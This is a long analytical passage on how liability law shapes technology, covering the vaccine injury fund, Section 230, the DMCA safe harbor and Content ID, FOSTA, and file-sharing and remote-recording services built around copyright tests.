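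The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most of these claims out of the ordinary courts. An injured person applies to a federal fund and does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The fund typically pays less than a successful lawsuit did. Buyers and makers of vaccines finance it through a tax on each dose, which from 1988 to 1992 was $4.56 for DPT but only 6 cents for a vaccine against diphtheria and tetanus alone. The tax was higher for vaccines that were riskier, or at least drew more claims. But a company whose DPT vaccine was safer than its rival's paid the same $4.56, so the tax did not replace the incentive to improve safety that lawsuits had given individual makers.

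People can still sue over avoidable injuries caused by a vaccine maker's negligence, so the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, overstates the Act's effect when it complains in *Restoring the Balance Between Children's Interests and Public Health* that the Act removed the economic incentive that had held vaccine developers accountable for safety. In 2011, however, the Supreme Court held that the Act bars defective-design claims, the ones most likely to make a company change a vaccine's design. As with nuclear power, most of the responsibility for safety passed to a regulator, in this case the FDA.

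The best-known evidence on invention comes from *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein 2004), which examines three policies that made vaccines more profitable: the 1986 fund, a 1991 recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu shots. Using difference-in-differences, it compares clinical trials of vaccines against the affected diseases with trials of vaccines against up to 26 other diseases between 1983 and 1999. The policies added about 1.2 new trials a year for each affected disease, up from about 0.5 before, and after seven years they also led to more approved vaccines.

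The policies appear to have moved existing ideas into human trials. Finkelstein found no clear rise in patents or in animal trials, which come earlier. Companies that already sold vaccines responded first, presumably because they had candidates previously set aside as unprofitable.

Her main result combines the effects of the liability fund and two policies that raised demand, so it does not isolate the fund's effect. Her figures for individual vaccines are better evidence of that effect.

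| Disease | New trials a year, 1983–86 | New trials a year, 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Pertussis (fund) | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus (fund) | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Polio (fund) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella (fund) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of 26 diseases not affected by any of the policies | 0.09 | 0.6 |

Makers of polio and measles vaccines received the same protection, but trials of those vaccines rose by less than trials for the unaffected diseases. Nearly all the increase came in pertussis and in diphtheria and tetanus. Finkelstein counts a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease, so some of those trials probably appear in both groups. Very good vaccines already existed for three of the four groups of diseases, which left companies little to improve. The pertussis vaccine was the likely exception, and its side effects led to many of the lawsuits. Lower liability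 may have encouraged companies to develop a better one, but the earlier lawsuits had also given them a reason to do so.

Kim and colleagues separated the effect of the fund from that of policies that raised demand, using data on 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995. They estimate that the fund increased output by about 4 million doses a year for each protected vaccine, but they found no statistically significant effect on prices or clinical trials. Wider Medicare coverage increased output by as much as 20 million doses and added about three trials a year. The study included only four protected vaccines, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on trials, and its data stop before the busiest year for pertussis trials in Finkelstein's figures. Still, both studies suggest that the prospect of more customers encourages new vaccines more than protection from lawsuits does.

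Congress mainly wanted to keep existing vaccines on the market, and by that standard a rise in output matters more than a rise in trials. Finkelstein thinks most of the research the fund encouraged was probably wasteful, because companies were competing for the same customers with vaccines no better than the old ones. She estimates the waste at roughly $20 million a year for each disease, and argues that preventing even a small fall in childhood vaccination would be worth far more.

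In this case Congress was responding to the industry. Drug companies had lobbied for much the same protection since the 1970s, but Congress acted only after more than ten years, prompted by lawsuits and by the withdrawal of so many companies that vaccine supplies were at risk. The lobbying does not seem to have been timed to benefit a product about to come to market. Finkelstein found no increase in trials before the policies began, and none of the policies immediately followed the approval of a new vaccine for a disease it covered.

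## Legal immunity for websites that host other people's content

Ten years after Congress set up the fund for vaccine injuries, it protected internet companies that carry or host other people's content from most lawsuits over that content. It did not create a fund for people harmed by it. The rule is called Section 230, after its place in the Communications Act.

### Two rulings on bulletin boards

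American law has traditionally held newspapers, as publishers, responsible for damaging falsehoods in their pages, even those written by readers. Bookshops, as distributors, are liable only if they knew about a falsehood and kept selling the book. In the early 1990s it was unclear which rule applied to an online service that carried thousands of messages a day.

In Cubby v. CompuServe, the makers of a newsletter sued CompuServe, an early online service, over remarks about them in a rival newsletter called Rumorville. CompuServe carried Rumorville, which covered broadcasting, but an outside firm wrote and uploaded it. In 1991, a federal judge in New York compared CompuServe to a library and ruled in its favour because it had not known about the remarks.

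In 1995 a New York state judge reached the opposite result for Prodigy, a competing service that advertised its editorial control over its bulletin boards. A user had accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued for $200 million. The judge held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because of the control it had advertised. Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit in return for an apology, Chander reports. (The firm's founder and its president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

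Together, the rulings gave online services a reason not to moderate, since CompuServe had won without reviewing anything and Prodigy had lost after trying to keep its boards clean. The Prodigy judge expected the market to solve this, because customers who wanted a moderated service would pay enough to cover the extra risk. Chander doubts it. A service can screen for indecent words cheaply, but checking the factual claims in thousands of posts might cost more than customers would pay.

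### What Section 230 provides

The Prodigy ruling alarmed the industry, which went to Congress. Lawmakers added Section 230 to the Communications Decency Act of 1996, whose main purpose was to criminalize displaying indecent material to children online. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in 1997 but left Section 230 in force. The section's heading in the U.S. Code, "Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material," does not mention the immunity it is known for.

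The section has two main protections. The first bars courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, which reverses the Prodigy ruling. The second protects a service that removes, in good faith, material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A site can therefore delete some posts without becoming responsible for the rest.

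A site loses protection for material that it helped to create or develop, even in part, so lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 covers chatbots. The immunity does not apply to federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. It overrides inconsistent state law, so a state legislature cannot restore the newspaper rule for websites. In 1998 Congress required providers to tell new customers that parental-control tools exist, but did not make the immunity depend on doing so.

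Judges made the protection broader than the text required. In 1995 a hoaxer on America Online (AOL) posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number as the contact. Zeran received death threats. He argued that AOL should at least be liable as a distributor, because he had told it about the posts. In 1997 a federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a company facing liability after every complaint would delete whatever people complained about.

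Chander (2016), in *The First Amendment as Killer App*, quotes an objection from the law professor Danielle Citron. Congress headed the key clauses "Good Samaritan", and supporters of the Act expected services to screen out offensive material voluntarily. On Citron's reading, courts could therefore have treated the immunity as a safe harbor, protecting only sites that made an honest effort to monitor. Instead, they also protected sites that knew about bad material and ignored it.

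### What liability would cost per post

Suppose a site receives a million posts a day, and one in 100,000 defames somebody and does $50,000 of harm. That makes ten defamatory posts and $500,000 of harm a day, or 50 cents per post. If advertisers pay $2 per thousand views and the average post gets 50 views, a post earns 10 cents. If the site were liable as a publisher and every victim recovered damages, it would lose 40 cents per post before its other expenses. Even if only one victim in five recovered them, damages would use up all its income.

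Moderation would not make up for a lack of immunity. A moderator who earned $20 an hour and spent 30 seconds on each post would cost about 17 cents a post, and 30 seconds is too short to find out whether a restaurant poisoned a customer.

A distributor's liability leads the site to delete lawful posts, as the appeals court feared. If users complain about 1,000 posts a day, including the ten defamatory ones, each of those posts has a 1% chance of costing the site $50,000. Leaving a post up therefore carries an expected loss of $500 and protects only 10 cents of income, so the site will delete all 1,000, of which 990 are lawful.

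Section 230 lets the site keep its 10 cents. Ten people still bear the $500,000 of daily harm unless they can find the people who wrote the posts and recover damages from them.

### The copyright safe harbor

Section 230 left out copyright, which threatened many sites more than defamation did. American courts can normally award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If one post in 1,000 infringed and cost the site $750, the damages would average 75 cents for every post on the site. In 1993 a federal court in Florida held the operator of a computer bulletin board liable for Playboy pictures that users had copied, whether or not he had known about them.

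A White House task force said in 1995 that it would be premature to reduce internet companies' risk of liability for their users' copyright infringement. By 1998, copyright owners and internet companies had agreed on a compromise, which Congress enacted in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The compromise, Section 512 of the copyright title of the U.S. Code, contains four safe harbors: for carrying data, making temporary copies, hosting what users store, and linking to material, as a search engine does.

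A host that knows about infringing material, or about facts that make the infringement apparent, must remove it promptly. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It also has to register an agent to receive complaints, close the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate cases, and accommodate standard technical measures for protecting copyright. Complaints follow a fixed procedure:

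1. The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the copy.
2. The host removes the copy and tells the user who uploaded it.
3. The user may send a counter-notice claiming a mistake.
4. The host restores the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the owner has gone to court.

The procedure favours the copyright owner. A complainant swears under penalty of perjury only that they are authorised to act for the owner. A user who objects must swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give a name and address, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. A host risks damages if it ignores a valid notice, but owes the user nothing for a removal that follows the procedure. Users have some protection, because anyone who knowingly misrepresents material as infringing can be liable for the resulting losses.

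| | Section 230 | Section 512, for hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Main claims covered | Defamation, negligence and most other claims over users' posts | Copyright infringement |
| Duty after a complaint | None | Remove the material promptly |
| Effect of knowing about the material | None | Protection ends unless the host removes it |
| Help in identifying the user | None | The owner can get a subpoena from a court clerk |

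Section 230 gives websites nearly unconditional immunity, but it failed as a defence about a third of the time, and a year had often passed before a site won, according to a study by David Ardia that Chander cites.

### From takedown notices to automatic filters

YouTube, the largest video site, searches for infringement even though Section 512 does not require hosts to do so. Viacom, which owned MTV and Paramount, sued YouTube for more than $1 billion in March 2007, and that October YouTube introduced the system now called Content ID. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their songs and films, and software compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, leave it up and track its audience, or collect the advertising income.

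YouTube now handles far more copyright claims than Congress could have expected in 1998. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* reported more than 722 million claims through Content ID in the first half of 2021. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports 2.2 billion for that year, more than 99% of them made by automated detection. Van der Sar (2026), in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, reports a further 14% rise in 2025, to nearly seven million claims a day.

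The law professor Matthew Sag has argued that private arrangements of this kind developed under the influence of the safe harbor and made platforms gatekeepers again. The conditions in Section 512 help explain why. Viacom alleged that YouTube knew about infringement on its site and profited from it, and YouTube could have lost its protection on either ground. A filter reduced that risk and made copyright owners less likely to sue. YouTube would have had much less to fear from Viacom if its immunity had been as broad as Section 230's, and it might never have attracted investors under the strict liability of the 1993 ruling.

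YouTube also had commercial reasons for the filter. Music companies and studios were more willing to license their work to a site that could identify it, and copyright owners collect advertising income from the great majority of matches instead of blocking them. TorrentFreak puts the total paid through the system at more than $12 billion. Liability probably explains when the filter arrived and why it favours copyright owners, while advertising explains much of its growth.

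Automatic enforcement makes mistakes, but their number is unknown. Van der Sar notes that uploaders rarely dispute a claim, but those who do win more than half the time. People with strong cases are the most likely to object, so the error rate across all claims is probably much lower than among disputed ones. The ordinary takedown form attracts more abuse. YouTube's reviewers thought that over 6% of removal requests sent through it in 2025 probably made false claims of ownership.

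The filter later influenced the law. A 2019 European directive requires large sharing sites to make their best efforts to keep out works that owners have identified to them. Legislators could hardly have required this if no company had shown that it was possible.

### Did American law make Silicon Valley?

Chander credits Section 230, Section 512 and weak American privacy law with much of Silicon Valley's success. He bases this on a comparison of the United States with three other places. Google helped fund the research.

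The European Union's Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 protects hosts until they learn of illegal material. It did not cover search engines, set no fixed procedure for complaints, and let national governments impose duties of care. Injunctions were also easier to get in Europe than in the United States. The auction site eBay faced similar trademark claims in both places. An American appeals court largely sided with eBay in 2010, but the European Court of Justice held in 2011 that a marketplace loses its protection if it plays an active role in the sales.

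In 2009, South Korea's Supreme Court held four web portals liable for posts that defamed one man. It said portals had to delete slanderous posts even if the victim had not asked them to. A 2001 Japanese law did not protect providers that had reasonable grounds to know about a violation. Until 2010, Japan also had no copyright exception for the copying that search engines do. Chander says Google and Yahoo therefore kept their search servers abroad. His evidence is a 2009 blog post by a Google employee.

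Facebook told investors in 2012 that it faced a greater risk of claims over users' actions in some countries outside the United States. A company has good reason to be accurate when it tells investors about risks. Chander also repeats the story that Google's founders told the British government they could not have started the company in Britain, but acknowledges that journalists have disputed it.

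The legal differences were real, but they may not explain the commercial ones. The usual alternative explanation is venture capital. Chander (2016) replies that investors stayed in Silicon Valley because their earlier bets had paid off, and that those bets paid off because the law protected the companies. That may be true of social networks, but Silicon Valley already had large venture capital firms backing chip and computer companies by the early 1970s, and Amazon, Yahoo and eBay all began before Section 230 became law.

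The dates support Chander's argument about the next generation of companies, because the rule came first, as it did for Wi-Fi. Google started in 1998, Facebook in 2004 and YouTube in 2005, so none of them could have lobbied for the protections of the 1990s.

Market size is harder to dismiss as an explanation. An American site could reach hundreds of millions of people in one language, while a German site had far fewer German speakers to reach. Network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join, then enlarged any early lead. By mid-2011 Facebook had 44.3% of the German market, according to a survey that Chander cites, and its strongest local rival had 9.5%. Network effects are compatible with the thesis, however, since they could have turned a small legal advantage in 2004 into a large lead by 2011. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the legal head start from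 those of the larger home market.

Internet companies also grew under stricter rules. South Korea's Cyworld opened in 1999, five years before Facebook, and Naver has long led Google in Korean search. China makes platforms responsible for policing their users, and Tencent and ByteDance grew there, though China also kept out most of their American competitors.

Chander answers that American companies could protect foreign ones, because a government that attacked a local site would implicitly be threatening Facebook too. That cannot apply to Cyworld's first five years, before Facebook existed. His other reply, that legal risk made it harder for foreign companies to raise money and try new features, is more convincing.

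Small awards may explain part of the Korean case, because the size of damages can matter more to a website than how strict the rule is. The largest judgment against a portal in 2009 was about $5,700. If damages were that size instead of $50,000, the imaginary site's legal cost would fall from 50 cents a post to less than 6 cents, which its 10 cents of advertising per post would cover.

How much the statutes mattered depends on what American judges would have done without them. The Prodigy ruling came from a trial court and did not bind other courts. In 1999 New York's highest court ruled for Prodigy in another case, over obscene messages that an impostor had sent in a boy's name, and it relied on ordinary defamation law rather than Section 230. On copyright, a California court had already refused in 1995 to hold an internet provider directly liable for its users' copying, and the House said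 that the 1998 safe harbor essentially wrote that result into statute. Judges might have protected websites anyway, but more slowly and with less certainty, and a delay of several years could have kept investors from funding start-ups.

Netflix offers a cleaner comparison than the one between Facebook and Cyworld because the company, the software and the year were the same everywhere, although the law involved concerned privacy, not immunity. In 2011 Netflix connected its service to Facebook, so that people could show friends what they had watched, in 44 of the 45 countries where it operated. It left out the United States, where a 1988 statute barred video rental companies from revealing a customer's rentals without consent each time. Damages started at $2,500 per violation, so a single violation for each of Netflix's roughly 20 million American subscribers would have cost $50 billion. Netflix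 lobbied and Congress relaxed the rule, but by then the law had kept the feature out of the country for more than a year.

### A partial repeal in 2018

Congress removed part of the immunity in April 2018 through the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). Websites that carried advertisements for sex had been using Section 230 to defeat lawsuits by trafficking victims. FOSTA let victims bring federal civil claims when a site's own conduct amounted to sex trafficking, and it let states prosecute such conduct. It also created a federal crime of running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The change applies even to conduct from before the law passed. FOSTA kept the protection for sites that remove content in good faith.

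Craigslist, a site for classified advertisements, closed its American personals section within two days of the Senate's vote, before the president had signed the bill. It said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. DuPont had stopped selling materials for implants for similar reasons. Personal advertisements on Craigslist were free, so the company lost almost no revenue by closing the section, but lawful users lost it along with the traffickers. Reddit, a discussion site, banned several forums in the same week.

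The closure of Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, is weaker evidence. Federal agents seized it five days before FOSTA became law, and prosecutors charged its owners under older statutes. Section 230 had never protected anyone from federal criminal charges.

The GAO found that by March 2021 prosecutors had brought one case under the law's new criminal provision, and no court had awarded a victim damages under the law. Prosecutors told the GAO that older statutes had been working well. The GAO also reported that sites had moved abroad and the market had scattered across many platforms, which made evidence harder to collect. Sex workers' organisations said their members had lost income and ways of screening clients. Their surveys reached only people who chose to answer, so the results cannot be used to estimate how common those losses were.

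Hardly anyone had used FOSTA in court, so it changed what websites offered mostly through fear. Craigslist quickly closed its personals section and publicly cited the law as the reason, which is some of the best evidence that immunity affects which services exist. But FOSTA added a threat of prison as well as civil liability, so the closure does not show what lawsuits alone would have done. Online dating also survived, and Facebook, which had supported the bill, announced its own dating service less than three weeks after the president signed it. The law seems to have affected who ran such services more than whether people could find them.

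### The people who bore the harm

Chander compares the immunity to the subsidy that Horwitz thought nineteenth-century judges had given to industry. In one of his examples, someone using a computer in Berlin put a false profile of the actress Christianne Carafano on a dating site, with her home address and telephone number. She sued the site's owner, and in 2003 a federal appeals court called the consequences "serious and utterly deplorable" but held that Section 230 barred her claim. She could then sue only the person who had posted the profile, whom she might never have identified. Chander points out that a notice-and-takedown rule would not have helped her either, because the site had hidden the profile once it learned of the problem.

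People in her position are scattered and do not know in advance that they will be victims, so they seldom lobby. Chander contrasts them with Hollywood, which is organised and rich and won a stricter rule for copyright than defamation victims got. The sites reflect this difference. YouTube built an elaborate system to find stolen songs, but no comparable system exists for finding lies about private people. This is partly because software can match a recording against a reference copy but cannot easily tell whether an accusation is true. Nobody knows how to build a filter that can, so liability could not make companies install one.

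Critics' strongest argument is that immunity gives sites too little reason to adopt available safety measures. Suppose the imaginary site could halve its defamation by spending 5 cents a post on identity checks and faster responses to complaints. This would save victims 25 cents a post but save the site nothing, so a site that cared only about profit would not do it. Advertisers and users may still push the site to act, and most large sites remove much material that the law allows them to keep.

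A 13-year-old girl joined MySpace, then a leading social network, by claiming to be 18, and a 19-year-old man she met through the site assaulted her. Her family sued, arguing that MySpace had been negligent in not checking ages. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claim, so no jury considered whether a careful company would have checked.

Another law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, gave sites a reason not to verify their users' ages. It requires a parent's consent before a site collects personal information from a child under 13, but a site for general audiences has that duty only if it actually knows the child's age. Sites therefore banned children under 13 and accepted whatever birth date a new user typed. *Consumer Reports* estimated in 2011 that nearly 7.5 million children under 13 were using Facebook. The age limit and the unchecked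 birth date came from this law and are now familiar around the world.

Congress has since applied the copyright model to intimate images posted without the subject's consent. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove such images, including fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. Like Section 512, it encourages platforms to act on complaints, but also to delete material before checking whether the complaint is justified.

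Courts have also allowed some claims about a service's own design. Snapchat, a messaging app, had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. The parents of two teenagers who died in a high-speed crash in 2017 sued Snap, the app's maker, arguing that the filter encouraged reckless driving. In May 2021 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because it concerned Snap's product, not anything a user had published. Snap withdrew the filter the following month, saying that people hardly used it. That may be true, but Snap had kept the filter for years while lower courts were dismissing such claims.

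## Systems designed to pass a legal test

Snap dropped one feature after losing in court. Some companies have designed whole systems around the wording of a legal test. These systems can contain parts that an engineer would have no other reason to build, such as thousands of antennas where one would be enough. Such parts are the clearest evidence that law can change the form of a technology.

### From Napster to Kazaa

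Napster, which appeared in June 1999, let people copy songs from each other's computers over the internet. The songs stayed on users' hard drives, but a central server kept an index of them. When a user searched the index and chose a song, the server connected the user's computer to one that had it. By February 2001 Napster had as many as 26 million active users, who traded nearly three billion songs that month.

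American courts could hold a company responsible for copyright infringement in three main ways. It was a direct infringer if it made the copies itself. It was a contributory infringer if it knew about other people's infringement and materially contributed to it. It was vicariously liable if it had the right and ability to control the infringers and profited from their infringement. In 1984, after film studios sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder, the Supreme Court had held that selling a device does not make a company a contributory infringer if the device is capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later.

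Napster never held songs itself, so it was not a direct infringer, unlike My.MP3, which kept songs on its own servers and lost in court in 2000. But Napster failed the other two tests, as von Lohmann (2006), a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains in a legal guide for programmers. Record companies had given Napster a list of 12,000 infringing files, so it knew what its users were doing, and it could block any user, so it had control. In February 2001 a federal appeals court held that the Betamax defence did not protect a company in that position. The copyright safe harbor for carrying data did not help either, because the songs never passed through Napster's own network. Napster tried several filters, but none was accurate enough to satisfy the trial judge, and it went bankrupt.

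In *When Code Isn't Law* (2003), the law professor Tim Wu compares programmers who design around a law to tax lawyers, who look for gaps between a law's purpose and what it covers. Copyright owners had almost never sued people for copying at home. They sued publishers, record manufacturers and other businesses that could distribute copies in bulk. A network without such a business would leave copyright owners with only millions of home users to sue.

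Two programmers at a company owned by AOL released Gnutella in March 2000, three months after the record companies sued Napster. AOL withdrew it, but other programmers carried on the work. Gnutella had no central server. Each computer passed a search request to its neighbours, which passed it on to theirs. Wu says the design was intended to avoid a lawsuit like the one against Napster. Gene Kan, one of Gnutella's developers, wrote that the record industry was making programmers aware of the legal consequences of their inventions.

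Gnutella's design made searching inefficient. On Napster, a search took one request to one server. Suppose each Gnutella computer passes a request to three others that have not yet seen it, and the request stops after seven steps. The search generates 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 + 2,187 = 3,279 messages, yet reaches only a third of 1% of a network of a million people. In July 2000 a court order threatened to close Napster, and thousands of its users tried to move to Gnutella, which crashed and stayed unusable for more than a month. Nobody could make Gnutella's users contribute, either, and researchers at Xerox found that almost 70% of them shared no files.

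Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis found a compromise in FastTrack, the network behind Kazaa, which other companies licensed for the programs Grokster and Morpheus. FastTrack made users with fast connections "superpeers", whose computers kept temporary indexes of other users' files. If each superpeer in the example indexed 100 users, the same 3,279 messages would search the files of 327,900 people. This brought back the index but kept it on users' computers, outside the companies' control. Legal risk also influenced where the companies were based. Kazaa's parent was incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific country that Wu says was noted for having no copyright law, and Grokster kept its servers on the Caribbean island of Nevis.

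In April 2003 a federal judge ruled for Grokster and for StreamCast, the maker of Morpheus. He found that if either company closed, its users could keep sharing files "with little or no interruption". Courts had rejected the Betamax defence in earlier file-sharing cases, and the Congressional Research Service describes this as the first in which a court accepted it. An appeals court agreed in 2004, holding that the companies did not know of particular infringements because the design was decentralised, and that they had no control over how people used the software.

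From September 2003, the record companies sued thousands of users. The new designs had moved much of the legal risk from the file-sharing companies to their customers.

### What the law taught programmers

In *Peer-to-Peer File Sharing and Copyright Law*, an earlier edition of his guide, von Lohmann (2003) told developers they had two options, "total control or total anarchy". They could watch and police everything their users did, or build a system in which policing was impossible. He advised companies that chose anarchy to sell a program rather than run a service, with no way to switch the program off remotely and no licence agreement that let them expel users. They should not offer customer support, because answering someone who had trouble downloading *The Matrix* could be evidence that the company knew about the infringement and helped with it. They should also avoid automatic updates,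 because copyright owners could argue that a company able to update its program could add a filter.

Some of this advice would make a product worse. Customers usually want support, and automatic updates are now the normal way to repair security flaws. Von Lohmann thought that users should control updates for security reasons too, but he listed the feature as a legal danger. His advice is good evidence of the incentives that developers faced, though not of how many followed it. (His organisation defended StreamCast in court.)

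Suppose each user of a file-sharing service does $10 of harm to copyright owners. A filter would cost the company $4 per user and prevent $8 of the harm. Removing the central index would cost the company $3 per user in slower searches and lost customers, and would prevent none of the harm.

| Design | Cost of the design | Damages the company pays | Total cost to the company | Harm to copyright owners |
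|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central index | $0 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Central index with a filter | $4 | $2 | $6 | $2 |
| No central index | $3 | $0 | $3 | $10 |

The company removes the index because the control test excuses it from paying for harm that it cannot stop. If it had to pay for the harm under every design, removing the index would cost it $13 and the filter would be cheapest. A test based on control therefore gives a company a reason to give up control, even when it could use that control to prevent the harm. Napster's trouble with its filters suggests that a good filter may not have been available at any reasonable price in 2001, so a stricter rule might have closed these services instead of improving them.

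Peer-to-peer networks also have engineering advantages, since they need no expensive servers and keep working when one computer fails. Those advantages explain why users sent files directly to each other, as they already did on Napster, but not why Gnutella gave up the central index. Elkin-Koren (2006) concludes in *Making Technology Visible* that legal considerations dictated many of these designs and made some less efficient, with slower downloads and worse searches. Napster's more efficient design had already worked for millions of people.

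Bram Cohen, by contrast, designed BitTorrent to make downloads faster, and released it in 2001. BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, and people who are still downloading pass on the pieces they already have. A central server called a tracker recorded who had which pieces, and ordinary websites listed the available files, which made it easier to weed out fakes. Those servers and websites were easy to sue, and several large ones closed in late 2004 and early 2005. In May 2005 BitTorrent released a version that needed no tracker.

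Elkin-Koren treats the new version of BitTorrent as an example of liability changing design. The timing fits, but BitTorrent said its aim was to make publishing files easier and cheaper, so the legal motive is less certain than it is for Gnutella. People sharing a file still needed somewhere to post the small file that pointed to it, so the change removed only one of the targets.

Not every system designed to avoid liability succeeded. Aimster, another file-sharing service, encrypted its users' traffic and argued that it could not know what they were copying. In 2003 a federal appeals court called this wilful blindness and treated it as knowledge. Aimster had also published tutorials that encouraged people to download popular copyrighted music.

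### The Supreme Court changes the test

In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the rulings in favour of Grokster and StreamCast. It held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The Betamax defence does not protect such a company, even if its product also has lawful uses. In effect, the court judged the companies by their intent rather than by the design of their systems.

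The opinion, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reprints, contains plenty of evidence about that. StreamCast had designed an earlier program to attract Napster's users, and one proposed advertisement called its software the "#1 alternative to Napster". Its chief technology officer had said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because that was the best way to get into the news. Grokster had put hidden codes on its website so that people searching for Napster would find it. Both companies earned more from advertising as more people used their software, and neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files. A statistician hired by the film and record companies had found that nearly 90% of the files on the FastTrack network were copyrighted.

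The ruling did not settle how much protection the Betamax defence gives a company that avoids promoting infringement. Three justices read the defence narrowly and three read it broadly, while the other three did not say. The ruling did not ban decentralised file sharing. One company could lawfully distribute a program that would make another company liable, depending on what each had said about it.

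Von Lohmann revised his advice, moving the warning against promoting infringement from sixth place to second, after the advice not to make copies. He replaced "total anarchy" with "no control", but still told developers to choose between that and total control. He also suggested leaving out features such as tools for hiding a user's identity, which copyright owners might present as evidence of bad intent. Some ordinary features became safer. Merely knowing about infringement, or offering technical support and updates, is not enough for liability, according to the headnotes in the Supreme Court Reporter (2009). But in the Grokster case the support messages counted as evidence because some helped people play copyrighted films.

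An intent test is much harder to design around than a control test, but vaguer. Elkin-Koren objects that the court used the lack of a filter as evidence of intent, which comes close to requiring developers to build one. The lack of a filter matters only when something else suggests an unlawful aim, but developers cannot be sure what a court will treat as a sign of one. She expects some developers to be too cautious and investors to avoid the field.

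She also criticises the Aimster ruling's idea that a company should be liable if it could have prevented infringement cheaply. The price of a filter depends partly on the law. If internet providers have to install filters only when cheap ones exist, they have a reason not to pay anyone to develop one. Under strict liability they would have to pay for the harm whether or not a cheap filter existed, so they would want one and engineers would have a market for it. Negligence and strict liability led to the same design in the earlier heater example because it took the switch and its price as given. Copyright owners would pay for some of the research, but Elkin-Koren thinks they would have trouble using the results, since they do not run the networks.

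### A separate copy for every customer

In March 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recording service that needed no recorder in the home. When a customer pressed a button on the remote control, Cablevision would store the programme on hard disks at its own premises. Film studios and television networks sued, claiming only that Cablevision itself would infringe their copyrights, not that it would help its customers to infringe. Much of the case therefore depended on who made the copies.

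According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008), Cablevision split its stream of channels in two. One stream went straight to viewers. The other passed through two temporary stores, which held no more than 1.2 seconds and 0.1 seconds of each channel and were constantly overwritten. If a customer had asked to record a programme, the system saved it to a part of a disk allocated to that customer, so if 100,000 customers recorded the same programme, Cablevision kept 100,000 copies.

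If each copy takes up 2 gigabytes, 100,000 recordings of one programme would fill 200,000 gigabytes. Even at 10 cents a gigabyte, that is $20,000 of disk space, compared with 20 cents for a single copy. Cablevision had no technical need for separate copies, since cable companies already ran video-on-demand services, which send a film from their computers to whoever requests it. It used them for a legal reason. Cablevision argued that when it played a recording back, it was sending one customer's own copy to that customer's home, and so was not performing the programme "to the public", which would require a licence.

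A trial judge, Denny Chin, ruled against Cablevision in 2007, but the Second Circuit reversed his decision in August 2008. The temporary stores did not infringe because the Copyright Act counts something as a copy only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". For the recordings, the court asked whose "volitional conduct" had made the copy, according to Filewrapper's *Second Circuit* (2008), a post on a legal blog. It decided that the customer who pressed the button had made it, as with a home video recorder. The court also accepted that sending a customer's own copy to that customer was not a public performance. It warned that companies could not escape all liability just by giving each subscriber a separate copy.

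Aereo, a New York start-up, tried to go further by streaming broadcast television to subscribers over the internet without paying the broadcasters. It filled a warehouse with thousands of antennas, each about the size of a dime. When a subscriber chose a programme, Aereo assigned them an antenna, saved a separate copy and sent it to them a few seconds behind the broadcast. One ordinary antenna could have supplied every subscriber. The company chose New York because the Second Circuit's rulings bind federal courts there. *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) quotes a press report that Aereo had engineered its model specifically to take advantage of the Cablevision ruling.

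In 2013 the Second Circuit ruled for Aereo. Chin, by then an appeals judge, dissented and called the system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance". In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo by six votes to three. The majority compared Aereo to the early cable companies, which picked up broadcasts with a shared antenna. Congress had changed the law in 1976 to make those companies pay, and the majority thought Aereo's hidden technical differences did not matter to viewers or broadcasters. The majority said it was not deciding about remote storage, so Cablevision's design survived. Aereo then applied for the licence available to cable companies, but the Copyright Office refused to process the application. Aereo filed for bankruptcy that November.

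| System | Design feature | Legal test it addressed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | Songs stay on users' computers | Who makes the copies | Lost in 2001 because it had knowledge and control |
| Aimster | Encrypted traffic | Knowledge | Lost in 2003 |
| Gnutella | No central server | Knowledge and control | Nobody had sued its developers by 2003 |
| Grokster and Morpheus | No company-run index | Knowledge and control | Won in 2003 and 2004, lost in 2005 over intent |
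| Cablevision | A separate copy for each customer | Who makes the copies, and whether playback is public | Won in 2008 |
| Aereo | A separate antenna and copy for each customer | Whether playback is public | Won in 2013, lost in 2014 |

The law shaped all six systems, but the results did not suit the people who wrote it. Congress gave copyright owners an exclusive right to perform their work in public so that others would have to pay for it. Instead of paying, Cablevision and Aereo bought a great deal of hardware that benefited neither viewers nor copyright owners. Subscribers helped pay for that hardware.

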